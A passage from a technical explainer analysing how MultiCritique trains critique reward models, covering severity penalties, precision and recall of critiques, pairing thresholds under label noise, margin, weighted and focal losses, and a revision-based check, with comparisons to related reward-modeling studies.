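Yao and colleagues kept 1,871 responses with the critic and 2,043 without it. The model they trained on the smaller set scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 7.24 for the model trained on the larger set. But the size of the penalties may have contributed little to this improvement. If the ratings are whole numbers, as they are in the paper's examples, any cap above 0 and below 1 selects the same responses. Yet the reported scores rise from 7.37 with a cap of 0.05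 to 7.50 with a cap of 0.15, so either some ratings were fractions or something other than the cap caused the increase.

This method doesn't check the critic's work, so if the critic reports an error that isn't there, a sound response gets a lower rating. MultiCritique counts that mistake against the critique instead. Capping MultiCritique's totals at 5 would reduce the penalty for length, but it would also leave critiques B and C tied.

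### Counting omissions with precision and recall

To count omissions, a scoring method needs some record of what the critique should have mentioned. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, have GPT-4 write one. Their method, MetaCritique, works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the user's question and a reference critique of the response, which should cover everything wrong with it.
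2. GPT-4 splits both the reference critique and the critique under review into the smallest claims that make sense on their own.
3. GPT-4 decides which claims in the critique under review are true, and which claims in the reference critique it also makes or implies.

The results give three scores:

precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique

recall = reference claims that the critique covers / all reference claims

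F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

False alarms lower precision and omissions lower recall. F1 is high only if both are high.

For the Moon response, suppose the reference critique makes two claims, one about Aldrin and one about the Pacific. Add a critique D, which corrects the astronaut and says nothing else. If we count each unit as one claim and ignore the severity ratings, the two methods compare as follows:

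| Critique | MultiCritique total (lower is better) | Precision | Recall | F1 (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Empty | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

MultiCritique's total ranks D and the empty critique above A, while F1 ranks A first and the empty critique last.

Omissions also made a large difference to the scores of real critiques. Sun and colleagues scored critiques by people and by four models. The human critiques had the highest average precision, 83%, so a score based only on what a critique contains would have put them first. But their recall was only 61%, and by F1 they came fourth out of five. People made few false claims but also few claims in total, 3.3 per critique in the team's test set compared with 8.1 for models.

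Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on 100 questions with flawed answers, covering reasoning, question answering, entailment and summarization. Two postgraduates judged the individual claims, a third reviewed their work, and the team computed F1 from these human labels. For model-written critiques, GPT-4's F1 scores correlated at 0.89 with the human-based ones. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlation was 0.39. The correlation was 0.67 for precision alone and 0.83 for recall alone.

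This comparison is somewhat unfair to the simple ratings because the human-based scores use the same formula, reference critiques and division into claims as MetaCritique. The high correlation therefore shows that GPT-4 labels claims much as people do, but not that people who read two critiques would prefer the one with the higher F1.

Recall is also only as good as the reference critique. If GPT-4 misses a flaw, a critic that finds it gets no credit for recall. Sun and colleagues warn that recall works poorly for creative tasks, because a story can be improved in many ways and no reference critique will list them all. F1 also gives every claim the same weight, so missing a dangerous error lowers the score no more than missing a typo.

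MultiCritique could borrow the idea with little extra work, because its merged critique already collects what four critics found. If a critique lost 5 points for each flaw in the merged critique that it failed to mention, critique A would still lose 1 point in total, D would lose 5, the empty critique 10 and C 11. Flaws that all four critics missed would still carry no penalty, and any false alarm that survived the merging would now count against critiques that rightly left it out.

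### How reliable are GPT-4's labels?

The totals are only as accurate as GPT-4's sorting of the units. Sun and colleagues provide some indirect support for that sorting, finding that when GPT-4 judged whether claims in critiques were true, it matched the human labels 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as another person did. But GPT-4 only had to choose between true and false in that test, which excluded code questions, while MultiCritique requires it to choose among seven categories on 123 kinds of task.

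Lan and colleagues report a figure for human agreement that appears to concern the critics' ratings of how serious a response's flaws are, rather than the penalties for errors in a critique. Three annotators assigned severity scores to a sample of 200 instances, and their agreement with MultiCritique's scores averaged 0.77, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. The paper uses "severity score" both for the penalties and for the ratings inside critique units, which run from negligible to severe. But the passage describes the scores as severity ratings included in the critiques, and a chance level of 0.25 fits a choice among four levels, while seven categories would give about 0.14. The 0.77 therefore supports the critics' ratings, but it does not measure whether GPT-4 recognises a false alarm or whether a false alarm should carry a penalty of 5. The same is true of two other figures in that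 passage, an agreement of 0.86 across repeated runs and 0.78 among the four critics.

Lan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B repeat GPT-4's checking on 200 samples. Claude agreed with GPT-4 on whether a unit was correct in 71% of cases, and Qwen did in 72%. They conclude that MultiCritique doesn't depend critically on GPT-4. However, the comparison doesn't show which model was right when they disagreed, and it covers only whether a unit was correct, not which type of error it contained. The models would agree 50% of the time by chance if correct and faulty units were equally common. If most units were correct, chance agreement would be higher and 71% would be less impressive.

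Ranking critiques takes more than agreement on single units. If disagreements were independent, two models that agree on 71% of units would agree on all four units of a typical critique only about a quarter of the time. The effect of a disagreement on the total depends on the error category. When one judge considers a unit correct, another adds 1 point by labeling it a wrong severity or 5 by labeling it a false alarm.

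## How large must the gap between two critiques be?

Lan and colleagues turn two critiques of the same response into a training pair only if their accumulated severity scores differ by more than 5. The critique with the lower score is the chosen one. This pairing threshold removes pairs that GPT-4 may have put in the wrong order by mislabeling a unit or two. It also removes many correctly ordered pairs, so a developer has to decide how much data to give up for cleaner labels.

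### What a threshold of 5 lets through

For the response about the Moon landing, critique A has a score of 1, B has 10 and C has 6. The merged critique, which the preprint adds to the ranking, has 0. These four critiques form six possible pairs:

| Pair | Gap | Passes? | Chosen critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 9 | Yes | A |
| A and C | 5 | No | – |
| B and C | 4 | No | – |
| Merged and A | 1 | No | – |
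| Merged and B | 10 | Yes | Merged |
| Merged and C | 6 | Yes | Merged |

A and C are left out because the gap must exceed 5 and theirs is exactly 5. This loses a good pair, since A ranks above C under any positive penalties. Leaving out the pair B and C makes more sense, because their order depends on the exact penalties.

The largest penalty for a single unit is also 5, so a critique needs at least two faulty units before it can be the rejected one. Two critiques that differ only by one false alarm never form a pair, so the reward model has to learn how bad a single false alarm is from pairs that differ in several ways.

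A threshold of 5 protects against a single labeling mistake. Changing the label of one unit changes a critique's total by at most 5. The penalties are whole numbers, so every pair that passes has a gap of at least 6, and one mistake can't reverse the order or produce a tie. Five is the lowest whole-number threshold that guarantees this. Two mistakes can reverse the order, since a critique that deserves a 0 gets a 10 if GPT-4 labels two of its sound units as false alarms.

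Lan and colleagues don't make this argument. In the preprint, they say only that they "determined" the threshold to be 5, and they don't report testing any other value in either version of the paper.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the merged critique, which is automatically scored 0 whatever errors it contains. Under the preprint's procedure, this critique can never be the rejected one, because no score is below 0. Any critique that is more than 5 points worse than another critic's is also at least that much worse than the merged critique. Since each critique can be rejected in favor of those from at most three other critics, the merged critique would be the chosen one in at least a quarter of the pairs before the revision check, if every qualifying pair entered the data. In the Moon example, it is the chosen one in two of the three pairs.

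The reward model might then learn to reward the style GPT-4 uses when it merges critiques, whether or not the content is accurate. This is an inference from the pairing rule, and Lan and colleagues didn't measure it. Comparing the reward model's accuracy on pairs with and without a merged critique could test it.

Only about 6% of the possible pairs end up in the training data. Five critiques of each of 32,100 responses form 321,000 pairs, and the final dataset has 19,700. The threshold and the revision check both removed pairs. Lan and colleagues may also have taken at most one pair per response.

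### Why a wide gap is more trustworthy

Suppose that a perfect judge would measure a difference d between two critiques, and that GPT-4's labeling mistakes add a random error e. The observed gap is then g = d + e. Assume that d and e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and that their standard deviations are t and s. For a given observed gap, the true difference is then also normally distributed, with

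mean = g × t² / (t² + s²)

standard deviation = s × t / √(t² + s²).

The pair is in the wrong order if the true difference has the opposite sign from the observed gap. For a positive gap g, the probability of this is

P(wrong order) = Φ(−g × t / (s × √(t² + s²))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Lan and colleagues don't report s or t, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose each critique has four units, and each unit's label has a one-in-four chance of being off by 3 points in either direction. The standard deviation of the error in one total is √(4 × 0.25 × 3²) = 3. The difference between two totals contains two such errors, so s = 3 × √2 = 4.24. If t is 5, the order is wrong for about 36% of pairs with a gap of 2, 14% of pairs with a gap of 6, and 4% of pairs with a gap of 10.

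Averaging over all the gaps above a threshold shows what the threshold costs:

| Threshold | Pairs that pass | Share of these in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 76% | 16% |
| 5 | 45% | 8% |
| 10 | 13% | 2% |

For every 100 pairs, raising the threshold from 0 to 5 removes about 19 that are in the wrong order and 37 that are in the right order. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes only about 3 more in the wrong order, along with 28 more in the right order. At some point the lost data must matter more than the remaining mistakes, but the formula can't be used to find that point, which depends on how much wrong labels hurt the reward model and how much extra pairs help it.

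The right threshold also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the errors were half as large (s = 2.12), a gap of 2 would be wrong 19% of the time and a gap of 6 only 0.5% of the time. A developer who replaces GPT-4 with a more accurate judge therefore has good reason to try a threshold below 5.

A fixed threshold doesn't suit critiques of every length, either. Under the same assumptions about each unit, the total for a ten-unit critique is noisier, and s rises to 6.71. A gap of 6 is then wrong about 30% of the time instead of 14%, or somewhat less often if true differences between long critiques are also larger. A threshold that rises with the number of units would treat long and short critiques more evenly.

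Labeling errors cancel out when they affect both critiques equally. Critiques B and C both claim that the Moon landing was in 1968, and GPT-4 labels both claims as false alarms. If GPT-4 were wrong about the year, both totals would fall by 5 and the gap between them would stay at 4. The formula treats all labeling errors as independent, so it can understate how reliable the gap is between critiques that make the same claims.

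### When a large gap is wrong

The calculation assumes that GPT-4's mistakes are random. If it repeats the same mistake, a large gap can favor the worse critique. Suppose a response says three times that a film came out in 1998, when the correct year is 1999. One critic corrects all three sentences, while another misses the error and makes one sound remark about style. If GPT-4 also treats 1998 as correct, it labels the three corrections as false alarms, and the better critique loses 15 to 0. With the values above, the formula gives a gap of 15 less than a 1% chance of being wrong.

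Raising the threshold doesn't help in such cases, because it removes pairs with small gaps and keeps this one. Systematic mistakes can therefore make up a growing share of the remaining pairs. MultiCritique is particularly vulnerable to these mistakes because GPT-4 is both a critic and the judge, and also writes the reference responses that the critics see. A false claim in a reference response could mislead the critics and the judge in the same direction.

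An experiment on response pairs shows how strongly a judge can shape the data it selects. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the chosen one. They scored both answers with an existing reward model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, grouped the pairs by the gap between the two scores, and trained a separate reward model on each group. They tested these models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

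A model trained on pairs where Qwen's scores strongly agreed with the votes picked the better response 85.4% of the time. When Qwen's scores strongly disagreed with the votes, a model trained on the votes was right only 15.8% of the time. Reversing its choices would have made it right 84.2% of the time, almost as often as the first model, so it had evidently learned the opposite of Qwen's preferences. Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering with a reward model mainly selects data that match that model's preferences, and they warn against assuming that all the rejected data are noise.

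In their experiment, the votes were at least a second source of information. In MultiCritique, GPT-4's labels determine both which critique wins and whether the pair passes the threshold, so nothing at this stage can correct errors in those labels. The revision check is the first step that uses other evidence.

### Thresholds for response pairs

Several teams have studied score gaps between paired responses, but their results are only indirect evidence for critiques because the scores come from different judges and have different scales. For example, a gap of 5 between two sums of penalties has no fixed equivalent on a rating scale.

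The most direct test is in *COIG-P* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about a million Chinese response pairs. Fifteen language models answered some 92,000 requests, and eight of them scored the answers. To choose a minimum score gap between the two answers in a pair, the team took 1,000 requests, paired all the available answers and filtered the pairs at several thresholds. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each filtered set and tested it on AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese-language tasks judged by GPT-4o. The results generally improved up to a threshold of 2.0 and gradually declined after that.

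This pattern would be expected if low thresholds let in too many mistakes and high ones discard too much. However, all the pairs came from the same 1,000 requests, so a higher threshold presumably left less training data. The decline could reflect the smaller number of pairs, the loss of close comparisons, or both. The COIG-P team also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, so the test doesn't show which threshold produces the most accurate reward model.

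The threshold of 2.0 still let some bad pairs through. Two postgraduates checked whether the chosen response was correct and better than the rejected one in 240 pairs from the finished dataset. On average, 90.8% of the pairs passed, with rates ranging from 85% in mathematics to 95% in coding and chat. A similar check of a few hundred critique pairs would show how often the pairs that pass MultiCritique's threshold are in the wrong order.

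Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) also chose a gap of 5 in *Creative Preference Optimization*, but on a different scale. They trained language models on people's answers to creativity tests, which human raters had scored. The rescaled scores ran from 10 to 50, so a gap of 5 is one-eighth of the range. In MultiCritique, a critique with four units can lose at most 20 points, so the same gap is a quarter of that. Ismayilzada's team tried several thresholds and chose 5 as a compromise between avoiding noisy labels and preserving subtle preferences, but the paper doesn't give results for the others.

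Besides setting a threshold, Ismayilzada and colleagues used only answers on which all the raters agreed, excluded answers that scored below 20, and let each answer appear in at most ten pairs. A much lower limit on appearances would also keep MultiCritique's merged critique from being the chosen one so often.

### Do small gaps do any harm?

A threshold is worthwhile only if pairs with small gaps make a reward model worse. Wang and colleagues tested this by grouping StackExchange pairs by the difference in net votes and training a reward model on each group. They tested the models on five benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench. The last column is the plain average of all five accuracies:

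| Difference in votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 79.9% | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| 3–5 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| 6–10 | 85.5% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| 11 or more | 85.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap doesn't matter. The averages support this, but wider gaps raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 5 points and lowered it on RM-Bench by about 4. Part of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices factual errors inserted into a response, so close pairs may teach finer distinctions. With only four groups, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

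A popular question attracts more votes, so an answer can lead by 11 votes because it is much better or because thousands of people saw it. A gap in penalties doesn't have this problem, so it may be a better guide to quality.

The results were similar when Wang and colleagues measured the gap with Qwen's scores. Among pairs where Qwen agreed with the votes on the order, a larger gap added little. The pairs with the smallest gaps (0 to 0.7) produced a reward model that was 84.5% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 85.4% for the largest gaps (2.8 to 10). The smallest gaps also did slightly worse on most of the other benchmarks.

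Wang and colleagues removed every pair in which Qwen's scores and the votes gave opposite orders, without requiring a minimum gap. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% for pairs from Quora, another question-and-answer site, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for pairs from StackExchange. Filtering a larger StackExchange dataset with two reward models at once made no real difference (85.9% before, 85.7% after).

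The team attributes the contrast to StackExchange's stricter quality control, which leaves fewer bad labels to remove. That fits the noise calculation, in which filtering helps most when the scores are least reliable. But the experiment with reversed preferences suggests that the filtered Quora data may have worked better partly because they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to copy the preferences of a strong 72-billion-parameter reward model. If so, filtering critiques with a second judge would help only to the extent that the judge is good at assessing critiques.

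### The case for close pairs

Pairs with large gaps are usually easy to rank. Once the reward model gives the right order a probability of 95%, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of only 0.05, so the model learns very little from more pairs of the same kind.

Training on easy pairs may also prepare the reward model poorly for reinforcement learning. By that stage, the critic has already learned from the merged critiques, so many of its own critiques may contain only one or two errors. The reward model must then reward a flawless critique more than one with a single false alarm, but a threshold of 5 excludes such pairs from its training data.

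Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, deliberately included pairs of responses with close scores. They built ToolRM, a family of reward models for tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate software such as a flight-booking service. ToolRM reads two responses, writes an assessment of them and picks one. To label the training pairs, a program compares each response with a known correct answer and scores it from 0 to 1. Suppose the correct answer is one call with four arguments. If response X gets three of them right and response Y gets one right, and neither adds extra arguments, X scores 0.75 and Y scores 0.25, a gap of 0.5.

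Li and colleagues balanced their sample of 30,000 pairs so that it covered small, medium and large gaps as evenly as possible. They also balanced the sources of the data and prioritized complex tasks. When they sampled at random instead, ToolRM's accuracy on a benchmark of 2,983 pairs fell from 71.87% to 67.24%. The experiment doesn't show how much the balance of gaps contributed, because random sampling also upset the balance of sources and reduced the average complexity of the tasks (the number of calls and arguments) from 5.83 to 4.43.

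The team also selected for difficulty by discarding tasks that all the sampled responses got completely right, since these leave nothing to compare. They discarded tasks that no response got completely right too, because the request or the supposed correct answer was probably faulty. Difficulty can therefore indicate either a useful example or a bad one, and so can a small gap between critiques.

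MARS, a data augmentation method from 2026, goes further and favors pairs with small margins when it creates additional training data. It is unrelated to MultiCritique's revision check, which is also called MARS in the preprint.

ToolRM could use close pairs because a program with access to the correct answer produced its labels. If one response has three correct arguments and another has two, their order is almost certain. GPT-4's labels for critique units are much less certain, and in the noise calculation, more than a third of the pairs with small gaps were in the wrong order. A higher threshold therefore makes sense when the scores are noisier.

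A developer could also keep close pairs selectively. In the Moon example, the order of A and C depends mainly on whether C's claim about 1968 is a false alarm, and a second judge or a person could check that label. Keeping B and C as a pair should require stronger evidence, because their order depends on how the penalties compare as well as on the labels.

Lan and colleagues have already collected some of the data needed to choose a threshold, in the 200 samples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B rechecked. Adding up each judge's penalties would show how often the judges rank two critiques differently at each size of gap. This would measure random errors but miss mistakes the judges share. The next step would be to train reward models at several thresholds, using the same number of pairs each time, and test them on human-labeled critique pairs. The test set should include close pairs,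 or a high threshold will look better than it is.

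## Should the size of the gap enter the training loss?

Once a pair passes the threshold, MultiCritique's training data record only which critique is better. A pair with severity scores of 0 and 6 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 0 and 18, so the Bradley–Terry loss treats them alike. The reward model may still learn from the texts, but not from the labels, that some critiques are much worse than others. This could matter when the critic is trained with reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

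### Margins, weights and soft labels

The best-known way to use the gap is the margin loss, which researchers at Meta introduced for Llama 2 in 2023. It subtracts a number m, the loss margin, from the difference in rewards:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

If the chosen critique outscores the rejected one by exactly the margin m, the loss is 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss for a tie. The loss becomes small only when the lead is well above m. A developer can use the same m for every pair, which ignores the size of the gap, or let m grow with the gap. Another option, which needs no ratings, is to set m from the reward model's own confidence, as *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) does.

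Another method multiplies the loss by m, so that pairs with wide gaps count for more:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

A pair with m = 3 then has about the same effect as three copies of an ordinary pair.

Soft labels replace the certainty that the chosen critique is better with a probability α:

loss = −α × log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (1 − α) × log sigmoid(r_rejected − r_chosen).

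This loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability equals α, so it also penalizes a lead that is too large. With α = sigmoid(m), the loss is lowest at a lead of m.

Suppose two critique pairs have severity gaps of 6 and 18, and a developer divides each gap by 6 to get m = 1 and m = 3. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the rewards in a pair apart when the chosen critique's reward is higher by 1 and when it is higher by 3. A negative number means the loss pulls the rewards together.

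| Loss | Narrow gap, lead of 1 | Wide gap, lead of 1 | Narrow gap, lead of 3 | Wide gap, lead of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Weighted | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Soft label | 0 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |

At a lead of 1, the margin, the weight and the soft label all produce a larger gradient on the wide-gap pair than on the narrow-gap pair. At a lead of 3, the margin loss still produces as large a gradient on the wide-gap pair as the ordinary loss does on a tie, while the weighted loss produces very little gradient.

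Weighting is the riskiest choice if the label is wrong. Suppose GPT-4 put the wide-gap pair in the wrong order, and the reward model correctly favors the other critique by 3. The push toward the wrong answer is 0.95 with the ordinary loss, 1.00 with the margin and 2.86 with the weight. The pair about the film's release date, which GPT-4 put in the wrong order by 15 points, would get a weight of 2.5.

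### The focal ranking loss

Lan and colleagues use none of these methods. Their focal ranking loss ignores the severity gap and depends on P, the probability that the reward model itself gives to the recorded order:

P = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

loss = −(1 − 2 × max(0, P − 0.5))² × log P.

The squared factor is 1 when P is 0.5 or less, and it falls to 0 as P approaches 1. The loss comes from the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million response pairs. It is meant to prevent overfitting on the many easy pairs among them.

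| P | Factor | Ordinary loss | Focal loss | Ordinary push | Focal push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At P = 0.6, the focal loss is smaller than the ordinary loss but has a larger gradient, because raising P also shrinks the factor that multiplies the ordinary loss. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly or only barely correctly.

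This affects what a threshold does. The reward model soon assigns a P of 0.9 or more to most wide-gap pairs, which then contribute little to training. Mislabeled pairs continue to contribute, because the better the reward model becomes at judging critiques, the lower the probability it gives to a wrong label, so the factor stays near 1.

In the noise calculation for a threshold of 5, about 8 of every 100 remaining pairs were in the wrong order. Suppose the reward model has learned the true order of all 100 and is 90% confident in each. Under the ordinary loss, the 92 correct labels produce a total push of 9.2, against 7.2 from the 8 wrong ones. The focal loss reduces the push from the correct labels to 1.1 but leaves the push from the wrong ones at 7.2. If the model can't distinguish the wrong labels from the correct ones, its confidence settles at just over 81% under the focal loss, compared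 with 92% under the ordinary loss. If it can, it may memorize the wrong labels, although Lan and colleagues limit this by going through the data only once.

A threshold makes the focal loss safer by removing many random labeling mistakes. But it also removes close pairs, including difficult ones with correct labels. Mislabeled pairs may then make up much of what the reward model still has to learn from, especially where GPT-4 repeats the same mistake.

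On response pairs, the choice between the two losses has mattered little. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 80,000 pairs with several losses and tested the results on RewardBench. The ordinary loss scored 93.8, InternLM2's focal loss 93.4, and a hinge loss, which is zero once the lead reaches a fixed margin, 93.3. The focal loss did worse than the ordinary loss on ordinary chat (93.9 against 95.8), where one response is clearly bad, but not on difficult chat comparisons (91.5 against 91.4). The focal loss's neglect of easy pairs could explain this pattern, but so could chance, since there is only one score per loss and no error ranges.

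### Does the strength of a preference help?

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the ordinary, margin and weighted losses on the same response pairs. For most pairs, three to five annotators rated both responses for helpfulness and other qualities, then said whether the preferred one was slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). The team averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average that rounded to zero, which left 7,118. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, either from scratch or starting from a model that had already learned to predict the helpfulness ratings. Their RewardBench scores were:

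| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the rating model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The rating model scored 93.0 by itself, so only the weighted loss improved on it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that the margin loss can be high even when the model ranks a pair correctly, which may lead training away from correct predictions. They also expect weighting to reduce the influence of labeling errors, because people make more errors when the preference is slight. For critiques, a threshold on severity gaps already removes close pairs, so weighting may help less.

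The gains from weighting are less certain than they look, because the team chose among saved versions of each model by their scores on RewardBench itself. The benefit also nearly disappeared when the team used the three losses for DPO. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the resulting language models scored 52.8 (ordinary), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (weighted), with error ranges of about 3 points either way.

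MultiCritique gets its gaps by subtracting one critique's total from another's, and the same team tested a similar approach by deriving preferences from differences in helpfulness ratings. With those preferences, the best method scored 92.9 instead of 93.7, slightly below the rating model it started from. Subtraction may have added nothing that the rating model hadn't already learned. Direct comparison did add information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings.

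Soft labels seem most useful when many labels are wrong. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same response pairs in different random orders. They measured preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, averaged across the models. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, the strength was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models gave the rejected response a higher score on average even after training on the label. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the validation pairs in the strongest group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 16.4% in the most negative group.

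The team then compared margins equal to the strength with soft labels equal to sigmoid(strength). For a pair with negative strength, the soft label falls below 0.5 and reverses the original preference. They used the reward models to train language models, and GPT-4-turbo compared each language model with one trained in the standard way, on 100 requests of each kind. On harmlessness requests, the margin version won 22 and lost 6, while the soft-label version won 69 and lost 7. On summaries similar to the training data, where the labels were cleaner, the margin version won 65 and lost 25, while the soft-label version won 64 and lost 28. With a margin alone, the reward model's accuracy still declined late in training as it fitted the bad labels.

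### Doubts about margins from ratings

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) questions whether ratings are a good source of margins, since two annotators who agree on which response is better may still score it inconsistently. The paper instead has a judge compare two pairs and say which preference is stronger, so no one has to assign a number. During training, the preferred response's lead in reward in the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger pair, up to a fixed maximum.

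They tested the idea with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the responses. With the full dataset, they used the scores to decide which preference was stronger. With a sample of 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 made that decision. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, and the win rate is against plain DPO, as judged by a larger reward model:

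| Method | Accuracy, full data | Win rate, full data | Accuracy, 5,000 pairs | Win rate, 5,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Margin from score gap | 71.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Weighted by score gap | 72.1% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| Margin from comparing preferences | 71.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

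Weighting gave the highest accuracy in this table and the lowest win rates. A developer who chose a loss by accuracy on held-out pairs would have picked the one that improved the language model least. Another way of sampling the comparisons raised accuracy on the full data to 80.0%, but accuracy stayed high even when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with random ones, so the gain probably came from training on more weak preferences.

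These win rates may not carry over to a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from their starting point, so a margin directly makes the model change more. In MultiCritique, a margin would change the critic only through the rewards that PPO later uses.

### Using severity gaps between critiques

Lan and colleagues' experiments don't show whether severity gaps would improve a critique reward model, because their loss doesn't use the gaps. A developer who wanted to try this would first have to rescale them. Every pair that passes the threshold has a gap of at least 6, and sigmoid(6) is 0.998, so soft labels based on raw gaps would be almost the same as ordinary labels. Raw gaps would also make poor margins in a reward model like InternLM2's, whose loss includes a penalty that keeps rewards between −5 and 5. The difference between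 two rewards could therefore never reach 10, which is the gap between the merged critique and critique B in the Moon example.

A better soft label would be the probability that the recorded order is right. With the illustrative error rates from the noise calculation, the label would be 0.64 for a gap of 2, 0.86 for a gap of 6 and 0.96 for a gap of 10. The developer could then keep close pairs and give them little influence, instead of discarding those below a threshold. To set these values properly, the developer would need people to check a sample of pairs at each gap size.

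Even well-chosen soft labels couldn't reverse a mistake by GPT-4, because the same unit labels determine both which critique ranks higher and the size of the gap. Training several critique reward models, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues did for responses, could reveal pairs whose labels look wrong, but those models would still tend to learn any mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently.

Margins and weights would also amplify the biases in the severity scores. Long critiques would often lose by wide gaps, so the reward model would learn an even stronger preference for short ones. The merged critique would also gain influence, because every other critique loses to it by at least as wide a gap as to any other. Capping m would limit both effects.

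A developer could also train the reward model to predict each critique's severity score instead of using pairs. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, the model trained only on helpfulness ratings did about as well as the best pairwise model trained from scratch (93.0 against 92.7). This approach would use every scored critique, including those that never form a qualifying pair, but because the scores don't account for omissions, the model would learn to ignore them too.

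Comparing preferences would avoid using the penalty totals. GPT-4 could judge whether critique A beats critique B by more than the merged critique beats critique C, taking into account that C missed the wrong-ocean error. But its answers might be no more accurate than the totals. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 agreed with the order implied by the score gaps 75.4% of the time, and the data didn't show which was right when they differed.

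## Does the higher-ranked critique produce a better revision?

MultiCritique checks GPT-4's ranking of each pair of critiques by having small language models revise the response using each critique. The pair stays in the training data only if the critique GPT-4 ranked higher leads to better revisions. Lan and colleagues added this step because judging a critique is much harder for language models than critiquing a response.

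### How the check works

Lan and colleagues call the check MARS in the preprint and MARV in the published paper, but the procedure is the same:

1. Four models (InternLM2.5-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct) each rewrite the response eight times from each critique, which gives 32 rewrites per critique.
2. A response reward model, InternLM2-20B-reward, scores every rewrite. For mathematical problems, the team checks whether each rewrite reaches the correct answer instead.
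3. The pair stays in the data if the chosen critique's rewrites have the higher average.

The published paper doesn't give the number of pairs before the check, only the final 19,700, so the share that failed is unknown.

The check passes a pair if the chosen critique's rewrites have the higher average score, however small the lead, so a pair of equally useful critiques passes about half the time by chance. The check can also give the wrong result when the real difference is small. Suppose the scores of rewrites from each critique have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two averages of 32 scores then has a standard deviation of √(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.25. A chosen critique that is truly better by 0.2 passes 79% of the time, and one that is worse by 0.2 passes 21% of the time.

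Differences this small are realistic. In a preliminary study, Lan and colleagues had four small models critique and rewrite 1,280 responses, and the average reward rose by about 0.2, from −0.11 to 0.085. By comparison, the poor and middling responses in their dataset differ in reward by 2.1.

Even an unreliable check can reduce the share of pairs in the wrong order. In the noise calculation for a threshold of 5, about 8 of every 100 pairs were in the wrong order. If the check passes 79% of the correctly ordered pairs and 21% of the others, only about 2% of the pairs that pass are in the wrong order. Of every 100 pairs, the check discards about 19 correctly ordered ones and 6 wrongly ordered ones. This assumes that the check's mistakes are unrelated to GPT-4's.

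### Training without the check

To see what the check contributed, Lan and colleagues trained a second critique reward model on unchecked pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting critics on CriticEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 rates critiques with human-written ones as a reference:

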